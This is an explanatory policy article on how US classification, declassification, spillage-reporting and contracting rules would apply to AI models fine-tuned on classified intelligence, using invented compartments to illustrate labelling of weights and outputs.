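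Even copying a report into a training set may require permission. If a treaty or agreement protects a foreign government's Top Secret report, nobody may reproduce it without that government's consent. An American agency can also mark a report so that recipients must get its permission before passing it to another agency. A military command that trained a model on a report marked this way and let another agency's staff query the model would arguably be passing the report on.

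Derivative classifiers must put their names or identifiers on the new material. If a company's cleared engineers ran the training, one of them might have to put their name or identifier on the whole model. That engineer would rely on the guidance that the government must supply with every classified contract, which identifies the specific information that needs protection. The contracting agency makes the final decision on classification, so the Pentagon could use the contract to specify how a particular model should be labeled, without waiting for a new executive order.

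Some of the document rules suit models well. For example, anyone who draws on several classified sources must attach a list of them. Training software can produce a complete list of the files it used, whereas an analyst may forget something she read.

The Code of Federal Regulations also lets staff treat a draft as a working paper, which they must date, mark at its highest classification level and destroy when they no longer need it. If they keep it for more than 180 days, they must mark it like a finished product. Engineers save many versions of the weights during training, and they could treat most of these as working papers, which need simpler markings. If the agency kept a version from each month to make later retraining cheaper, it would have to fully mark those kept for more than 180 days.

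### One model trained on three compartments

Suppose an agency fine-tunes one model on reports from TALLOW and two other invented compartments, HERON and MARBLE. All the reports date from 2026, and six people have access to all three compartments.

| Training data | Highest level | People admitted | Classified until |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALLOW (informants' reports) | Top Secret | 40 | 2101 |
| HERON (intercepted radar signals) | Top Secret | 60 | 2051 |
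| MARBLE (satellite images) | Secret | 150 | 2036 |
| One model trained on all three | Top Secret | 6 | 2101 |

If the agency treats the model as containing everything in its sources, the last row follows from the ordinary rules. The model takes the highest level and the longest duration, and only the six people in all three compartments may use it. Most of the 150 people in MARBLE couldn't query the model, even though it was trained on their own compartment's images. The order also requires users to have a need to know the information, which is hard to establish even for the six because nobody can be sure in advance which information an answer will contain.

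The best available guide to marking a model's answers is the rule for database queries, which by default gives results the highest classification level in the database. Under this rule, if an analyst asked a model trained on Top Secret data to correct the grammar in an unclassified email, the corrected email would be marked Top Secret. She could ask the office responsible for the model whether a lower marking was right, but she would probably stop using the model for emails.

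The same rule forbids using such a result as a source for derivative classification. If she learned from the model that the launchers reached Port Velm on the night of 3 March, she couldn't cite its answer in an assessment. She would have to find the original report and take the marking from that. Checking the report is good practice anyway, because the model may generate false dates, but having to do so removes part of the advantage of having the fact in the weights. With a retrieval system and a model not trained on the intelligence, software could mark the answer from the passages it had fetched.

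The 2101 date comes from the report that exposes the harbour pilot. The agency might replace the model after two years, but it would have to guard every remaining copy for another 73 years or destroy it. The model could be declassified early only if the officials responsible for the source reports, or their successors or supervisors, agreed that none of the information in it was still sensitive. Contractors may not declassify anything, even after the date on the label has passed.

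Members of the public can request a declassification review, in which officials are expected to go through a record line by line and release what they can, but officials couldn't review a model's weights this way. The Atomic Energy Act separately protects information about nuclear weapon design, and documents containing it are exempt from automatic declassification, so a model trained on it might have no declassification date. Under the regulations, staff should also avoid mixing this information with other secrets in one document where practicable, but a model trained on both would mix them thoroughly.

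### The argument for a lower label

An analyst who has read the whole Port Velm report can still write an unclassified memo about the depth of the port's berths, because the memo's marking depends only on the information in it. An agency could argue that its model is unclassified for the same reason, since it learned the style of intelligence reports and nothing about the pilot. But a reviewer can't check the weights by reading them, as they could with the memo.

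The regulations' definition of redaction suggests how strong the evidence would have to be. A document is properly redacted only if recovering the classified information is "not possible using any reasonably known technique or analysis". An agency that applied this standard to a model would have to show that no known extraction method could recover a secret from it. Tests can find leaks but can't rule out ones the testers missed, and researchers keep publishing new extraction methods.

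The executive order also requires the lower level of classification where there is significant doubt about the right one, and an official eager to deploy the model might cite this provision. However, it seems to concern doubt about how much damage a disclosure would do, and exposing the pilot would clearly be extremely damaging. The order doesn't establish how to resolve doubt about whether the model can expose him.

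The agency therefore has to choose between a model that six people can use and a model whose safety it can't prove. The agency will face pressure to choose the second. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) tells security agencies to adopt AI faster and adapt the best commercial and open-source technology to their missions. The agency could try to set an acceptable risk, such as one leak in a million answers, but the classification rules have no category for information that a system discloses only occasionally.

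Separate adapters partly solve the problem. The agency could leave the base model unclassified and give each adapter the label of one compartment. The 150 people in MARBLE could then use the adapter trained on their images, though not the other two. The order takes a similar approach to documents. When only a small part of a document is classified, its author should put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable, so that more people can read the rest.

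### Unclassified files that add up to a secret

A model may need protection even if every file in its training set was unclassified, because the executive order's rule on compilations could apply to it. That rule allows a set of unclassified items to be classified if together they reveal an association that would damage national security and that no single item reveals. For example, maintenance requests from a hundred ships might each be unclassified but together show that half a fleet can't leave port.

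An official can review a compilation of documents and decide whether it is secret. The regulations then require instructions explaining when the items become secret together and when they don't. But nobody may know which associations a model has learned until someone asks it the right question. The researchers who disguised Paris as "City 50337" could check what GPT-3.5 had inferred only because they already knew the answer.

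This matters for the Pentagon's plan to begin with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. If testers found that the resulting model could predict something sensitive, they would have to refer it to an official with the authority to classify it. By the time the official decided to classify the model, copies might already be on ordinary computers. The department could reduce this risk by training the trial models inside the accredited site from the start, although that would make the trials slower and more expensive.

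The order's provision covers only items that are individually unclassified. An official would have to decide separately whether a set of Secret facts should together be classified Top Secret. Developers could ask for that decision before training if they knew which combinations to worry about, but a model is useful partly because it finds combinations that people haven't thought of.

### What staff must do after a leak

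Under the regulations, anyone who knows that classified information may have reached an unauthorised person must report it immediately. The agency must investigate and try to establish how much damage the leak did. If the information came from another agency or a foreign government, it must tell them too. It must also notify ISOO if a violation of the order involves a large amount of classified information or reveals a potential systemic weakness. A model that gave secrets to unauthorised people in ordinary use could easily meet both conditions.

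These duties depend on somebody noticing the leak. When a person emails a TALLOW report to the wrong address, the recipient can see the markings. But the colleague outside TALLOW who gets an answer mentioning a harbour pilot may have no such warning, and may think the model made it up. If she does report it, the security officer needs access to TALLOW to check it, and must reply carefully, because confirming the answer would complete the leak.

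The officer would then have to find out who else had received the secret. For a document, the officer could start with the access log or the email's address list. If the secret was in a model used by two thousand analysts, the officer could search its recorded answers for the pilot, but might miss some that described him in unexpected words. If the agency had erased the answers after each session to limit the number of copies, the officer would have nothing to search.

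If an engineer finds a Top Secret document in the training set of a model labelled Secret, the cautious course is to report it at once and stop people using the model. The duty to report covers possible compromise, so it applies even if nobody has asked the model about the document yet. Every server that holds the weights may be part of the spillage, and removing the document from the weights is far less certain to work than deleting a file.

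If a thief put the weights on a public website, the information in them would stay classified and would still have to be protected. The Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) also requires a contractor to notify the government if an employee downloads improperly released classified information, so an AI company's engineers couldn't simply download the stolen file to check whether it was theirs.

### Rights to the data and the weights

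In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance to its contracting staff on acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems. The guidance lists objectives a programme might have, including retraining models on new or specialised data, avoiding dependence on one contractor and transferring systems to coalition partners. It advises staff who expect to retrain a model to plan how to secure rights to the training data, the weights and the supporting documentation.

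In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis of the guidance, Trope counts nine references to retraining in fifteen pages. Trope objects that the guidance does not say whether the department, the original developer or one of the developer's competitors will do the retraining. A company that treats its model as a trade secret may refuse to let a customer change the weights, or may charge a great deal to allow it. If the company sells access to the model as a service, the department may not be able to reach the weights.

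Secrecy makes this harder to negotiate. Trope points out that the department may be unable to explain a classified purpose to a company whose staff lack clearances, and obtaining clearances can take more than a year. A company might therefore license its model for retraining without knowing what the new version is for, and object when it later finds out.

Owning the weights wouldn't entitle a company to take them away. According to the Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, the department's data controls prevent vendors from licensing out models they have trained on classified data. The institute says this makes it difficult to agree on licences and prices, likely because vendors usually hope to sell an improved model to other customers.

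When a contract ends, the contractor must by default return everything the government provided and hand over everything it was due to deliver. It may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects, and those copies remain classified. For a trained model, the agency should state in the contract that the weights are a deliverable and that the contractor may not keep a copy.

The contractor rules partly address what engineers remember from classified work. If an engineer later wrote down an idea for a commercial product and thought it might be classified, the company would have to protect the document and send it to the government for a decision. This depends on the engineer recognising the problem, which she may not do if she has learned that a certain way of preparing images gives better results but doesn't remember learning it from a secret satellite's pictures.

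### Americans in the training data

Rules separate from classification protect Americans from US intelligence agencies. The NSA and CIA may not gather intelligence inside the United States, and they face significant restrictions on gathering information about Americans abroad. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer in May 2026, reported that the government was finalising a classified contract for the NSA to keep using Anthropic's models. Officials said that the contract would include a carve-out to keep the model from being used on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted other companies' contracts to follow it.

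The reported wording limits how the agency uses the model, but it isn't clear whether those limits cover training. An archive of foreigners' calls will include some calls with Americans. The agency could forbid analysts to run the model on an American's messages and still have trained the model on them. If an analyst then asked about a foreign official, the model might reveal something an American had told that official in confidence.

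A contract meant to prevent this would have to mention training specifically. The agency would also need to identify the Americans in the archive before training began. Classification markings wouldn't help with that, because they show how secret a report is, not whose words it contains.

### Wrong labels on the source reports

All of these rules assume that the original reports are labelled correctly, which the Pentagon itself doubts. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an August notice to industry described the existing process as producing high error rates and frequent over-classification. Hundreds of officials make the original classification decisions with outdated software, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered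 a trial of ACME, an Air Force system that uses AI to help with classification, to start on a small scale within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) covered the rollout by late November.

One wrong label in a training set can affect the whole model. Suppose, for illustration, that one report in a thousand has a label that is too low. If the mistakes are independent, a set of 5,000 reports has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one. A model that the agency believed to be Secret would then almost certainly have trained on something more sensitive. Conversely, a single report wrongly marked Top Secret would raise the label of a model that should have been Secret.

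Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes in both directions. Wallin thinks most of the information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong label to be worrying. But an AI system could make mistakes faster than people do, and an adversary could piece together a secret from many declassified fragments. The Pentagon didn't immediately answer questions about which models ACME would use.

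ACME or a similar system could check a training set for wrong labels before training, while engineers can still remove a report. If the same system had also assigned the labels, it would probably miss its own mistakes, so people would need to check a sample by hand. The sample would have to be large, because if one report in a thousand were mislabeled, a reviewer who read 500 reports would have about a 61% chance of finding no mistakes.
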